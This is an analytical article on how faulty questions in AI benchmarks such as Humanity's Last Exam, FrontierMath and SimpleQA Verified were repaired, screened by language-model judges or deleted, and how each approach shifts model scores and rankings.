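The experts kept 668 questions unchanged, repaired 1,143 and labeled 689 uncertain. Some of the repaired errors were obvious. One medical question described complete paralysis of the nerve that moves most of the eye muscles, and the answer key placed the damage in the reticular formation, a diffuse network in the brainstem. The correct answer is the midbrain, which contains that nerve's nucleus.

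### Which questions the new scores cover

Zhai and colleagues ran each model five times per question and averaged the results. On what they call the full set, GPT-5.2's score rose from 33.35% to 43.3%. On the repaired questions alone, the seven models they reported gained 30 to 40 points.

The full set leaves out questions with pictures, but the team never states outright whether it includes the uncertain ones. The scores make it possible to check. If both versions contain the same questions and differ only in the repairs, then

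rise on the full set = share of questions repaired × rise on the repaired questions

For GPT-5.2 the share is 9.95/38.04, or 26%. It is also 26% for four other models, 24% for Qwen3-Max and 29% for DeepSeek-V3.2. If the team had dropped the uncertain questions from the second version, the share would have depended on how well each model did on them, and five models would have been unlikely to agree so closely. The full set therefore almost certainly consists of every text-only question in the exam, with the original answer keys kept for the uncertain ones, so the rise in scores comes from repairing questions and not from deleting them.

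For the score comparison, Zhai and colleagues counted a question as repaired only if its wording or answer had changed. If the 26% rate also holds for the questions with pictures, about 650 of the exam's 2,500 questions needed such repairs. The other 490 or so of the 1,143 repairs would then have changed only the worked solution, which isn't scored. So about 1,160 questions, nearly half the exam, passed review with their wording and answers intact.

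### Repaired questions turned out to be easier

The last column of the table gives each model's approximate accuracy on questions whose wording and answer stayed the same, including the uncertain ones. It is calculated from the other figures and the 26% share.

| Model | Full set before | Full set after | Repaired questions before | Repaired questions after | Unchanged questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
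| Gemini 3 Pro | 40.4% | 48.2% | 19.0% | 48.9% | 48% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 39.0% | 46.8% | 20.0% | 50.2% | 46% |
| GPT-5.2 | 33.4% | 43.3% | 14.4% | 52.5% | 40% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 30.0% | 38.8% | 14.2% | 48.2% | 36% |
| Qwen3-Max | 30.0% | 38.2% | 14.2% | 48.5% | 35% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 24.9% | 36.4% | 7.9% | 47.5% | 32% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 19.9% | 29.0% | 8.3% | 43.1% | 24% |

Every model scores higher on the repaired questions than on the unchanged ones. The last column is also the score each model would get if a builder dropped the repaired questions, so dropping them would have understated accuracy by about 3 points for GPT-5.2 and 5 for Grok. By contrast, dropping repairable items from ImageNet and SWE-bench Verified inflated scores.

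A likely reason for the difference is that the exam accepted only questions that leading models got wrong. A question with a correct key had to be hard to meet this condition, but an easy question could meet it if its key was wrong, so a question whose key has since been corrected may be easy. Wrong keys that remain among the uncertain questions also lower the scores in the last column.

The repairs broke a tie between Claude Opus 4.5 and Qwen3-Max but did not otherwise change the order of the models on the full set. The repaired questions separate the models less well than the unchanged ones, with accuracy ranging from 43% to 52% on the repaired questions and from 24% to 48% on the others.

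### Did the repairs favor the models' answers?

Both stages used models. In the first, a question could go back to the experts if strong models consistently failed it. Zhai and colleagues did not treat agreement among models as proof that an answer key was right, but agreement did not prompt another review either. A valid hard question therefore got more scrutiny than a question whose wrong key matched the models' mistake.

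In the second stage, a model received the question, the old answer and earlier models' responses, and proposed a corrected answer or left it blank if unsure. Under another prompt, a model chose among three proposals or rejected them all. The human experts made the final decision, but a model's plausible answer may have influenced them, especially on a question that takes hours to solve from scratch.

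The scores fit this worry. Grok correctly answers 24% of the unchanged questions and 43% of the repaired ones, while Gemini 3 Pro correctly answers about the same share of each. Kim and colleagues found that scoring models against another model's answers inflates the scores of weaker models, which matches this pattern. But the pattern would also appear if the repaired questions were easier, and the failure screen gives a good reason to expect that they are.

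Two other facts suggest that any bias was limited. Even the best model misses almost half of the repaired questions, so the experts cannot have copied all their answers from any one of these models. Qwen3-Max, which comes from the same company as the repair team, gained 34 points on the repaired questions, only the fourth-largest gain among the seven models. A direct test would compare the corrections of a repair team that had seen models' answers with those of a team that had not.

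### The 689 uncertain questions

Zhai and colleagues break down their verdicts by subject for the 1,832 questions that failed the first stage. In mathematics and in biology and medicine, reviewers found more than 92% of the question statements sound. They judged 37% to 38% of the answers wrong and left only 3% to 4% undecided.

In physics, engineering, the humanities and a category for other subjects, reviewers found fewer than 30% of the answers valid and left about two-thirds to three-quarters undecided. They left a similar share of the question statements undecided, which suggests that they mostly set whole questions aside instead of finding fault with a particular part.

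Much of this reflects how the team divided the work. It tried to repair questions only in mathematics, physics, chemistry, biomedicine and computer science, because it considered answers in those fields easier to verify. A humanities question that failed the first stage therefore went into the uncertain group, even if a historian could have fixed it easily.

Physics was within the team's scope, so the high share of undecided physics questions is harder to explain. Those questions may need more specialized reviewers than the team had. The physicists who worked with Ansari and colleagues were willing to rule on the exam's physics questions.

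Zhai and colleagues justify their caution by arguing that leaving out a question that may be valid "primarily reduces coverage without inducing measurement error". That holds only if the omitted questions resemble the rest in subject and difficulty. The uncertain group makes up 27.6% of the exam, so by the inflation formula, dropping it would raise a model's score by about 2.8 points for every 10 points lower the model scores on those questions than on the rest.

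Deletion would also shift the exam toward mathematics and the laboratory sciences. Suppose 280 of a test's 1,000 questions are in engineering and the humanities. Model P answers 30% of those questions and 50% of the rest correctly, while model Q answers 60% and 45%. Q leads on the whole test, 49.2% to 44.4%. If the builder drops the 280 questions as uncertain, P leads 50% to 45%, and a buyer who wants help with engineering would choose the wrong model.

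Zhai and colleagues avoided this by publishing the uncertain questions as a separate group. They labeled each question with the source of the doubt and the kind of expert who could resolve it. Anyone can report scores with and without the group, or resolve some of the questions later. But a user who sees the name "HLE-Verified" and runs the full set will still score models against hundreds of answer keys that nobody has verified.

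### How Epoch AI revised FrontierMath

FrontierMath consists of unpublished mathematics problems. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)* estimates that a typical problem would take a researcher in the right field several hours, and the hardest several days. The model submits a short program that returns its answer, and a grader checks the result. The original set had 300 problems in Tiers 1 to 3 and 50 in Tier 4. Tiers 1 to 3 range from undergraduate level to exploratory work for advanced graduate students, and Tier 4 is research level.

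According to *AI数学的最后一道高墙，塌了！GPT-6 Astra刷穿FrontierMath Tier 4* (2026), from the Chinese technology outlet 量子位, the FrontierMath review began after OpenAI, which funded the benchmark and has access to part of it, found more errors than expected during its own testing. Epoch AI had GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 look for suspect problems, then gave those problems to mathematicians.

On May 11, 2026, Epoch AI announced in a notice on *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* that the review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems, and that it believed most of the flags were correct. It released version 2 on June 12, after the human review.

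| Original set | Problems | Repaired | Removed | Removal rate | Share of faulty problems removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tiers 1–3 | 300 | 123 | 5 | 1.7% | 4% |
| Tier 4 | 50 | 12 | 7 | 14% | 37% |

The review found errors in 147 of the 350 problems (42%), more than the third that the models had flagged by May. Even if all of those flags were right, they caught only about 80% of the faulty problems, though that is still far higher than confident learning's recall on ImageNet. Epoch AI would have lost about 117 problems if it had deleted everything the models flagged, whereas the mathematicians repaired 135 of the 147 faulty ones.

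Faults were about equally common in both parts, at 43% in Tiers 1 to 3 and 38% in Tier 4. The removal rates differ because Tier 4 problems were much harder to repair. According to 量子位, professors and postdoctoral researchers wrote most of them, and each author spent weeks on a small research project, then condensed the result into one problem. If the result is false, correcting the answer key may require new research that perhaps only the author can do.

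### Scores after the repairs

Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) calls the errors "small but critical" and reports that after they were fixed, the rankings stayed similar while scores rose across the board. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 led at the time, with 87% on Tiers 1 to 3 and 88% on Tier 4. The Decoder's *Claude Fable 5 outpaces GPT-5.5 by 13 points on FrontierMath's toughest problems* puts GPT-5.5 at about 75% on Tier 4.

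Deletion can explain only a little of the rise in Tier 4 scores. Earlier in 2026, Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath* reported that models had collectively solved 20 of the 48 private problems, or 42%. If all seven removed problems were among the 28 unsolved ones, removing them would raise that share to 49%, a gain of 7 points. The rest of the difference between 42% and GPT-5.5's 75% must come from repairs, better models, or both. The 12 repaired problems could account for as many as 29 points.

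By the same count, at most 19 of the 28 unsolved problems could have been faulty, so a failure screen that flagged every problem no model had ever solved would have had a precision of 68% at best. At least nine of the problems were valid and hard, and models have since solved all of them.

Faulty problems had also made the benchmark look further from saturation than it was. In October 2025, Epoch AI gave GPT-5 another 100 attempts at each of ten problems it had never solved, and every attempt failed. Epoch AI concluded in *Less than 70 percent of FrontierMath is within reach for today's models* that the share of problems solved across all models' runs combined would probably level off below 70%. That may have been right for the models of the time, but more attempts don't earn credit on a problem with a wrong answer key. On the old Tier 4, a model that solved every sound problem and got no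 credit on the faulty ones would have scored about 60%.

Epoch AI now considers FrontierMath's Tier 4 saturated. 量子位 reported in September 2026 that GPT-6 Astra had scored 97.6% on it, by OpenAI's figures, and had solved the last problem that no model had solved before. Jay Pantone of Marquette University, who wrote the problem, said that earlier models had looked for numerical shortcuts but that this solution was close to his own.

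Models have therefore produced the expected answer to every remaining Tier 4 problem at least once, which is good evidence that the repaired answer keys are right. As of December 2026, the change log of Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* lists no further corrections.

The evidence would be weaker if the answers had leaked to the models, and OpenAI has access to part of the benchmark. But GPT-5.4 Pro solved 55% of the Tier 4 problems in the held-out part and 25% of the others, though Epoch AI found that the difference was not statistically significant. A leak would produce the opposite pattern, but this comparison used an earlier model than GPT-6 Astra.

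### What repair costs and what it can spoil

Dropping the faulty questions takes minutes, but repairing them requires people who can solve them. For Humanity's Last Exam, two teams worked independently on the 1,143 repaired questions, producing more than 2,200 proposals that people with a master's degree or doctorate had to compare. For FrontierMath, solving each of the 135 repaired problems once would take 675 hours, assuming five hours per problem.

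Some repairs also require running models again. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)* records two repairs from January 2026, one of which required this. The other fixed a faulty grader, so Epoch AI could regrade stored answers, and five GPT-5 and GPT-5.2 configurations gained credit. The repair that required new runs corrected a problem statement, and the stored answers didn't address the new version. Epoch AI reran every model that had scored above 10% on Tier 4, and only two versions of GPT-5.2 solved the corrected problem. The weaker models kept their old scores, which could be too low by one problem, or about 2 percentage points.

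Scores from before a large repair can't be compared with scores from after it. The Decoder compares Claude Fable 5's 88% with a score below 10% for Claude Opus 4.5 in early 2026. The earlier score must come from the old version, so part of the increase is due to mathematicians fixing the problems.

In some tests, most of the faulty items can't be repaired. *GAIA-Verified*, a corrected version of a test for AI assistants, found defects in 27 of 165 tasks, removed 18 as unrepairable and corrected the answers to the other nine.

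Repairs carry a subtler risk of making questions easier, since adding a missing condition may also hint at the method. When Zhai and colleagues repaired question statements, the models' average confidence in their answers rose by 2 to 11 points. They take this as a sign that the questions became clearer, but easier questions would also raise confidence.

Correcting only the answer key preserves a question's wording but can replace a specialist's answer with a textbook one. One repaired question concerned speculative decoding, in which a fast model drafts text and a larger model accepts or rejects each piece. It asked what share of the draft an engineer should expect to be accepted when using the same model for both jobs as a sanity check. The original answer was slightly less than 1, because the two jobs run different calculations on the chip and round differently. Zhai and colleagues changed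 it to exactly 1, which is correct in theory. An engineer who ran the check might well see slightly less than 1, so the question is arguably ambiguous, and they resolved it with the answer that most models would probably give.

For each repaired question, the team recorded whether it had changed the wording, the solution or the answer. Researchers can use these records to score reworded questions separately from those where only the answer changed. They can then check whether the new wording contains hints and whether the new answers came from models.

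## Question sets screened by language models

Human experts made the final decisions on repairs to Humanity's Last Exam and FrontierMath, but language models have had more influence over other question sets. Some builders let one model judge the items that other models failed, while some used models only to choose which items people should read. One team dropped easy questions after cleaning to keep its test hard.

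### Letting a stronger model decide

Joshi, Yin and colleagues (2026), in *Discriminative, Faithful, and Efficient VLM Evaluations*, built DatBench from 33 existing tests containing about 470,000 questions about images. They ran 27 small models on these tests, each with 1 to 10 billion parameters (the numbers that a network adjusts in training). When all 27 failed a question, they gave the image, question and answer key to a much stronger model, OpenAI's GPT-5.2, to check whether the key was wrong, the question ambiguous or the image resolution too low. They discarded the question if GPT-5.2 found any of these faults.

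The table groups the tests by ability. It leaves out one document test of 10,000 items, as the builders' own totals do.

| Ability | Items | All 27 models fail | Judge rejects | Share of failures rejected | Share of all items discarded |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spatial reasoning | 8,462 | 4,153 | 3,560 | 86% | 42.1% |
| Math and logic | 12,368 | 1,767 | 725 | 41% | 5.9% |
| Documents | 107,781 | 6,075 | 5,533 | 91% | 5.1% |
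| Diagrams and tables | 9,021 | 919 | 438 | 48% | 4.9% |
| Charts | 12,249 | 893 | 423 | 47% | 3.5% |
| Text in scenes | 13,990 | 576 | 371 | 64% | 2.7% |
| Counting | 39,080 | 802 | 491 | 61% | 1.3% |
| General questions | 220,413 | 3,304 | 2,112 | 64% | 1.0% |
| Locating objects | 36,961 | 559 | 328 | 59% | 0.9% |
| All | 460,325 | 19,048 | 13,981 | 73% | 3.0% |

The judge rejected 73% of the items that every model had failed. That rate is plausible, since most of the ImageNet pictures that all of Guo's classifiers missed also had wrong labels. The judge accepted most of the items that every model had failed in math and logic, but fewer than one in ten in document reading.

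The builders encouraged the judge to reject items. They told it that no current leading model had solved the item, and asked it to mark doubtful keys as wrong because they would rather discard a valid hard item than keep a bad one. Joshi and colleagues acknowledge that this policy "may sacrifice some valid frontier samples", meaning valid items that today's models all fail, but accept the loss because they have more items than they need. They do not report how often people agree with the judge. Even if only one rejection in ten was mistaken, the builders deleted about 1,400 valid hard items, compared with the 5,067 failed items they kept.

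The argument from surplus works for general questions, where the judge removed 1% of 220,000 items. It is weaker for spatial reasoning, where the judge removed 42% of 8,462. Joshi and colleagues attribute the 42% mainly to low resolution, but by their own counts the judge flagged 92% of the removed spatial items as ambiguous and only half as too low in resolution (an item could be flagged for several reasons). Nearly all of these items come from MME-RealWorld, a test of high-resolution scenes that people also find difficult. The judge may therefore have removed some of them for being difficult in the way the test's makers wanted.

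Deleting items that every model fails multiplies all scores by the same factor and leaves the ranking unchanged. In spatial reasoning, where this removed 42% of the questions, the factor is 1/(1 − 0.42), or about 1.7, so a model that had answered 20% of the questions correctly would score about 35%. The published scores rose much less because the builders also deleted questions that models could answer without seeing the image, such as what color a toilet is, and this lowered scores. That step removed 54% of the whole collection.

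DatBench also has a compact version, made up mainly of items that separate strong models from weak ones. Up to 20% of it is reserved for items that models failed but the judge had accepted as valid, so that later models can still show progress.

### Letting people decide

Vendrow and colleagues cleaned their "platinum benchmarks" until a perfect score was attainable. They themselves read every item that any of their models had missed, except in the fifteenth test, a set of yes-or-no questions about photographs called VQA v2.0. For that test, they relabeled all 600 items, whether or not a model had missed them.

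The researchers removed 662 of the 3,662 items, or 18%. Of these, 352 came from VQA v2.0, including a question about whether the people in a photograph know each other. Items in VQA v2.0 come in pairs with contrasting images, and the researchers dropped both if either image was ambiguous, so some of the 352 were probably sound. Among the text tests, the share removed ranged from none of 200 program-generated logic puzzles to 34% of the questions from SQuAD2.0, a reading test.

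On the 14 text tests, the average model still made 81 errors after cleaning, down from 216, so faulty items accounted for about 63% of the original errors. The share was 77% on SVAMP, a set of elementary word problems, and 48% on GSM8K, but only 5% on high-school math.

The models date from January 2025, and some of their remaining errors were surprisingly basic. In one item, someone stirs coffee with a pen and "it" gets full of ink. Most of the models misidentified what "it" refers to. Other errors led the researchers to more general weaknesses. Asked which of two events happened second, three models named the first event more than 85% of the time. A version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet sometimes rounded up a division result that was already a whole number, giving 738 buses instead of 737. A builder who assumed that errors on a nearly solved test must be noise, and deleted every item that a model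 got wrong, would also have deleted the evidence of these weaknesses.

A small example from statistics teaching also shows why someone should check questions before deleting them. McGee, Smith and Cabrera (2026), in *Beyond Accuracy*, gave 15 models 73 multiple-choice questions from three statistics exams. They then checked every question that at most one model got right against the original exam materials. Only two had a wrong answer key, both in the same high-school exam. One of these keys listed two sampling methods in the wrong order. The researchers corrected both keys and kept the other questions, which they describe as hard, dependent on an image, or dependent on the result of an earlier question. They do not say how many were of each kind.

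A question that depends on an earlier result was hard only because the researchers showed each model one question at a time, without that result. Restating the result would have fixed the question, but the researchers instead marked a model wrong if it replied that information was missing. GPT-5 and GPT-5.4-nano both scored 67.1%, but GPT-5 reached no conclusion on 19% of the questions and answered 10% incorrectly, while GPT-5.4-nano reached no conclusion on 7% and answered 26% incorrectly. Some of GPT-5's caution concerned images, but caution was the better response to a question that nobody could answer.

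### Dropping easy questions after cleaning

SimpleQA is OpenAI's collection of 4,326 short factual questions, many of them obscure. In *SimpleQA Verified*, Haas, Yona and colleagues at Google (2025) cut it to 1,000 questions and tracked the score of Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro at each step. The score combines the share of all questions the model answers correctly with the share of attempted questions it answers correctly. Gemini 2.5 Pro attempts 99% of the questions, so its score is almost the same as its accuracy.

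| Step | Questions left | Gemini 2.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|
| Original SimpleQA | 4,326 | 55.1% |
| Keep one question per source page | 3,095 | 54.3% |
| Drop questions with similar meaning | 2,871 | 54.4% |
| Drop questions with similar wording | 2,664 | 54.4% |
| Drop questions from sites that restrict AI companies' use of their pages | 1,855 | 55.0% |
| Balance topics and types of answer | 1,218 | 54.0% |
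| Drop questions with conflicting sources (non-numeric answers) | 1,117 | 56.1% |
| Drop questions with conflicting sources (numeric answers) | 1,073 | 56.5% |
| Accept a range for numeric answers | 1,073 | 58.4% |
| Drop questions that all leading models solve | 1,000 | 55.6% |

Only 145 of the 3,326 deletions were made because sources conflicted. Most of the other deletions removed near-duplicates, such as 118 of the 119 questions about the founding of Colombian municipalities, or balanced the topics. To find conflicts, Haas and colleagues compared the answer keys with the cited pages and with the answers of models that could search the web. Removing the 145 questions and correcting some other answer keys raised the score by 2.5 points.

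Accepting a range of numbers added 1.9 points without deleting any questions. The original grader had rejected a model's answer of 8,333 United Nations volunteers because the key was 8,282. The new key accepts anything from 8,199 to 8,365.

The cleaned test was easier than the original, so Haas and colleagues dropped 73 questions that all leading models answered correctly. Dropping them explains the whole fall in Gemini 2.5 Pro's score from 58.4% to 55.6%. The model had answered about 627 of the 1,073 questions correctly, and removing 73 of those leaves about 554 of 1,000.

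Like AFLite, this step deletes mostly sound questions and so raises the share of faulty ones, but the effect here is small. If 50 faulty questions remained among the 1,073, their share would rise from 4.7% to 5.0%.

The earlier steps could have had a larger effect. When Haas and colleagues chose among similar questions or thinned out a topic, they preferred questions that GPT-4o, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Claude 3.7 Sonnet had all answered incorrectly. Suppose 5% of 1,000 questions are faulty, and all three models miss the same 90% of the faulty questions and the same 40% of the valid ones. That leaves 45 faulty and 380 valid questions that all three miss. A question picked at random from this group would have a 10.6% chance of being faulty, about twice the original rate.

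Checking the sources after making these choices limited the damage, because the team could catch many of the faults it had collected. A builder who wants a harder test should therefore select for difficulty first and check afterwards. The team made its final deletion, of 73 questions, after the source check, though it did review the final set for problems such as imprecise dates.

Haas and colleagues also found that models with search tools score almost perfectly on the new test, which suggests that few wrong answer keys remain. But similar models had helped identify the questions to remove, so the high scores are partly a result of the cleaning.

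### How accurate are the models' verdicts?

To measure a detector's recall, people must also check the items it didn't flag. *Are We Done with MMLU?* (Gema, Leang and colleagues, 2025) reports such a check of MMLU, a widely used multiple-choice exam in 57 subjects. Fourteen experts reviewed 100 random questions from each subject, or 5,700 in total, to create a set called MMLU-Redux. They checked whether the question and the options were clear, how many options were correct, and whether the answer key named the correct one.

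More than 9% of the sampled questions were faulty, as were an estimated 6.49% of questions in the whole exam. In virology, the share was 57%. For one virology question, the answer marked correct was to send European and American army teams to West Africa to prevent Ebola outbreaks. Many of the virology errors probably arose when someone extracted quiz questions from a textbook.

The experts also made mistakes. Gema and colleagues measured their agreement beyond chance in five subjects, and it ranged from 0.64 to 1 (perfect agreement). Vendrow and colleagues had relabeled 100 of the same high-school math questions and disagreed with the MMLU-Redux expert on only one, where the expert had changed a correct answer to a wrong one. This suggests that flagging by disagreement missed few faults in this subject, though there were few to find.

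Gema and colleagues then asked four language models to find the faulty questions. With a few worked examples and instructions to reason step by step, Claude 3 Opus caught 49% of them. When it also received relevant passages from Wikipedia, it caught 83%, but its F1 score was only 29%. These figures imply a precision of about 15%, though this is a rough estimate because they seem to be averages over subjects. Flagging questions at random would have achieved a precision of about 9%. Deleting every question that Claude flagged would have removed roughly 2,000 or more valid questions.

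These models are from 2024. Later models have done better on FrontierMath and on part of ImageNet-Hard, but the tests differ, so those results don't show how much of the improvement comes from better models.

Even correct deletions can leave too few questions to rank models reliably. After Gema and colleagues set aside the faulty virology questions, 43 remained. They report that Llama 3.1 405B rose from 16th place to first in that subject, but it was 16th on a large public leaderboard and first among only ten leading models. On the 43 questions, first and tenth place were three correct answers apart.

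### Did the judges keep only the easy items?

Researchers can also use a judge to clean a test of other judges. For *PADMÉ*, Chang, Mao and Qi (2026) needed pairs of customer-service conversations, one clearly better than the other. They had an AI agent handle the same request twice, once under instructions to do well on a criterion such as friendliness and once under instructions to do less well. The answer key marks the first conversation as better. Two models then compared the conversations in turn, and the pair was dropped if either model preferred the second.

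Six people, in two panels of three, compared 150 of the pairs without seeing the answer key. The table is derived from the agreement rates Chang and colleagues report, with each panel's majority answer treated as correct.

| Outcome | Pairs | Key right | Key wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| First judge rejected | 36 | 14 | 22 |
| Second judge rejected | 10 | 8 | 2 |
| Kept | 104 | 88 | 16 |
| All | 150 | 110 | 40 |

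Screening raised the share of correct keys from 73.3% to 84.6%. Of the pairs the two judges rejected, 52% were invalid. The judges caught 60% of all invalid pairs but also discarded a fifth of the valid ones. Almost all of the benefit came from the first judge. The second rejected only ten pairs, eight of them valid, so it probably did more harm than good.

The rejected pairs were not noticeably harder for people. Annotators rated their confidence in each choice from 0 (a guess) to 2 (certain), and the average rose by only 0.02 after filtering, so the rejected pairs must have averaged less than 0.1 below the kept ones. The gap should have been much larger if the judges had mostly removed close calls. This is direct evidence that a model can remove bad items without leaving only those that people find easy, though it comes from only 150 pairs.

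However, human confidence does not show which pairs are hard for models. A pair survived only if both judges agreed with the key, so a pair that people find obvious but models tend to misjudge could disappear without changing the annotators' average confidence.

The finished test was still hard. Chang and colleagues had 25 models score each conversation separately, and counted a model as right if it gave the better conversation the higher score. Accuracy ranged from 37% to 85%. The best models may have little room to improve, since an evaluator that always agreed with the human majority would score only about 85%.

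Chang and colleagues also avoided losing whole topics by having the agent retry a task, under the same instructions, up to two more times when the judges rejected a pair. The retries raised the number of task and criterion combinations with an accepted pair from 770 to 1,000, out of 1,125 planned. Retrying is possible when a program generates the items, but a builder can't simply produce another version of an expert's exam question.

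### When the judge and the scored model share mistakes

In one GSM8K problem, Christina needs 0.75 gift bags per invited guest because a quarter of guests don't show up. She has invited 16 friends, and the bags cost $2 each. She needs 12 bags, so the answer is $24. Vendrow and colleagues list ten models from seven companies that all answered $18, apparently because they subtracted a quarter twice, once from the guests and once from the bags. The problem stayed in the set because a person worked it out. A majority vote among these models would have replaced the correct answer with a wrong one, and a model acting as judge might have approved the change if it made the same mistake.

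Showing the judge the key helps, because a model may recognize a correct answer that it couldn't find itself. Joshi and colleagues chose their procedure partly for this reason. But the judge can still reject valid items. In an invented example, two equally able models, X and Y, each answer 500 of 700 valid hard items correctly, and X also serves as the judge. When shown the keys to the 200 items it got wrong, X accepts 100 and rejects the other 100, which the builder then deletes.

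| Model | Before deletion | Correct answers among the 100 deleted items | After deletion |
|---|---|---|---|
| X, the judge | 71% | 0 | 83% |
| Y, if it shares most of X's mistakes | 71% | 20 | 80% |
| Y, if its mistakes are unrelated to X's | 71% | 71 | 71 or 72% |

An unrelated model ends up scoring about 12 points below the judge, although the two are equally good. The gap is much smaller for a model whose weaknesses are similar to the judge's.

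This problem does not affect comparisons among DatBench's 27 small models, because they all failed every item that the judge deleted. It would affect a comparison between GPT-5.2, which was the judge, and other strong models. The cleaned collection contains only hard items that GPT-5.2 accepted, and the items it wrongly rejected are gone.

Selecting for difficulty has the opposite effect, as it did on AdVQA. GPT-4o was one of the three models that Haas and colleagues used to choose hard questions, and it scored 3.5 points lower on SimpleQA Verified than on the original. Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4, successors to another of the three, lost 4.0 and 4.4 points. These were the only statistically significant falls among 13 models, and they don't show in the average, which hardly changed. Being related to a model used for selection can't fully explain the falls, because the newer Gemini models'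 scores changed little even though Gemini 2.0 Flash was the third model used.

In PADMÉ, OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b wrote the instructions that determined the answer key, produced some of the conversations, and served as the second judge. It may therefore have detected differences it had described itself, even where people saw none. Three of the 25 evaluators also overlapped with models used to build the test, and Chang and colleagues mark those evaluators' scores as possibly contaminated.

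Shared mistakes can also hide a faulty item from a detector, as they did in RVL-CDIP. Gema and colleagues found that in professional law and formal logic, leading models matched the answer key about as often on faulty questions as on sound ones, or more often. They suggest that the models had memorized MMLU's answers.

People can measure these problems by reviewing a sample of the test, as long as it includes items the models rejected as well as items they kept. Chang and colleagues found from 450 individual judgments that their second judge was mostly rejecting valid pairs. For DatBench, reviewing a random sample of a few hundred of the 13,981 rejected items would give a good estimate of how many valid hard items the builders lost.

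## Item response statistics as a detector of faulty questions

Some detectors use only a table of which models answered which items correctly, not the text of the questions. They need almost no extra computation once results from enough models are available. The statistics come from educational testing, where examiners use them to find bad exam questions.

### Ability, difficulty and discrimination

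Item response theory gives each model one number, its ability t, and each item two numbers, its difficulty b and its discrimination a. In the two-parameter version, the probability that a model answers an item correctly is

P = 1/(1 + exp(−a(t − b)))

A model whose ability equals the item's difficulty has a 50% chance of answering it correctly. Discrimination sets how steeply that chance rises with ability around this point, so an item with high discrimination separates models just below it from models just above it. A computer estimates ability, difficulty and discrimination together by searching for the values that make the observed right and wrong answers most probable.

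An item's information measures how much one answer narrows down a model's ability. *Is your benchmark truly adversarial?* (2024) gives the formula:

information = a²P(1 − P)

Information is highest when P is 50%, because the outcome is then hardest to predict. The table lists the information from three invented items, all with a discrimination of 2, for a current model with an ability of 0 and a later model with an ability of 3.

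| Invented item | Today's model: P | Information | Later model: P | Information |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy (b = −2) | 98% | 0.07 | almost 100% | 0.0002 |
| Matched to today's model (b = 0) | 50% | 1.00 | 99.8% | 0.01 |
| Very hard (b = 3) | 0.2% | 0.01 | 50% | 1.00 |

About 100 of the very hard items give as much information about today's model as one matched item does. For the later model, the reverse is true. A builder who shortens a test by keeping the items most informative about today's model would therefore drop the very hard one first. *Efficient Safety Benchmarking via Item Response Theory* (2026) describes a method of this kind for safety tests. The method discards items on which the models' results hardly vary, then ranks the rest by their total information across a group of models. That makes sense for reproducing today's scores with fewer items, but the shortened test may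 give little information about better models when they arrive.

If every model fails an item, the table of answers can't show whether the item is too hard for all of them or has a wrong key.

### The pattern that a wrong key leaves

When only some models fail a question, the pattern of failures gives more evidence about whether the question is faulty. Suppose a four-option question has the wrong answer marked as correct. Weak models that guess will choose the marked answer about a quarter of the time, while strong models will find the true answer and so almost never choose the marked one. Scores on the question then fall as ability rises, which means its discrimination is negative.

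In one GSM8K problem, a $20,000 car loses value "at a constant rate of 21% per year", and the model must find its price after three years. The answer key gives $7,400, which comes from subtracting $4,200 each year. A model that takes 21% off the remaining value each year gets about $9,861 and is marked wrong. Ambiguity can have the same effect. *Quantifying Variance in Evaluation Benchmarks* (2024) lists an item with a discrimination of −0.49 from HellaSwag, a test in which models choose the most likely ending to a short description. In this item, a weight lifter has raised a barbell to her chest, and three of the four endings have her lift it over her head.

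*Annotation Error Detection* (2022), a survey of methods for finding wrong labels, cites earlier evidence that items with negative discrimination tend to be mislabeled. *Do LLMs Give Psychometrically Plausible Responses in Educational Assessments?* (2025) repeats the stricter advice for human exams that even an item with low discrimination "might need to be removed from the test".

The next table shows why that advice is risky. It gives the results of six invented models on four items.

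| Invented item | Weakest | 2nd | 3rd | 4th | 5th | Strongest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Valid, easy | wrong | right | right | right | right | right |
| Valid, hard | wrong | wrong | wrong | wrong | wrong | right |
| Wrong key | right | wrong | right | wrong | wrong | wrong |
| Valid, with a tempting wrong option | right | wrong | right | wrong | wrong | wrong |

The last two rows are identical. A good trick question leads models with partial knowledge to choose a plausible wrong option, while weaker models guess and are sometimes right. Writers of adversarial items, which are meant to fool strong models, aim for this pattern.

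Negative discrimination can also arise when a test measures skills that do not rise together. *Diagnosing Model--Item Interactions in Language Model Benchmarks with LSIRM* (2026) points out that the two-parameter curve ranks models in a single order, so a model with higher ability must have a better chance on every item. Safety tests can easily violate this assumption. Suppose a test has 80 harmful requests that a model should refuse and 20 harmless ones that it should help with. A cautious model handles 78 harmful and 4 harmless requests correctly, for a total of 82. A second model gets 70 and 10, for a total of 80, and a permissive one gets 60 and 18, for a total of 78. Success on the harmless requests drops from 90% to 20% as the total rises, so a detector would flag them as a group. Yet they may all be valid, and they are the only items that measure whether a model refuses too much.

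Low discrimination is even weaker evidence of a faulty question. On MMLU, *Joint Estimation of Abilities and Item Parameters for Large Language Models* (2026) found the lowest average discrimination in college mathematics, abstract algebra and high school mathematics, so a rule that dropped low-discrimination items would disproportionately remove questions from difficult subjects. *Does Item Response Theory Generalize Across Languages?* (2026) compared translations of the same questions and found that an item's discrimination in one language correlated at only about 0.10 with its discrimination in another. The study attributes this to wording, though noisy estimates would also lower the correlation. In either case, dropping low-discrimination items would delete different questions from the English and German versions of a test.

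### Fantastic Bugs: fifty suspects from each of nine tests

Truong and colleagues, whose classification of faults opened this discussion, also built a detector from these ideas. They start from the common practice of reporting one average score per model. If that average captures everything the test reveals about a model, they prove, then all items measure a single ability, and a model that gets one item right is more likely to get any other right. They turn this into three statistics for each item:

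- The average tetrachoric correlation with the other items. This kind of correlation treats each right or wrong result as a cutoff on a hidden continuous scale.
- The scalability coefficient, which compares the item's links to the other items with what chance would produce.
- The item-total correlation, which compares results on the item with models' total scores.

All three statistics should be positive. A negative value means either that the item is faulty or that the test measures more than one ability. Truong and colleagues acknowledge that the method's usefulness depends on the assumption that the test measures a single ability.

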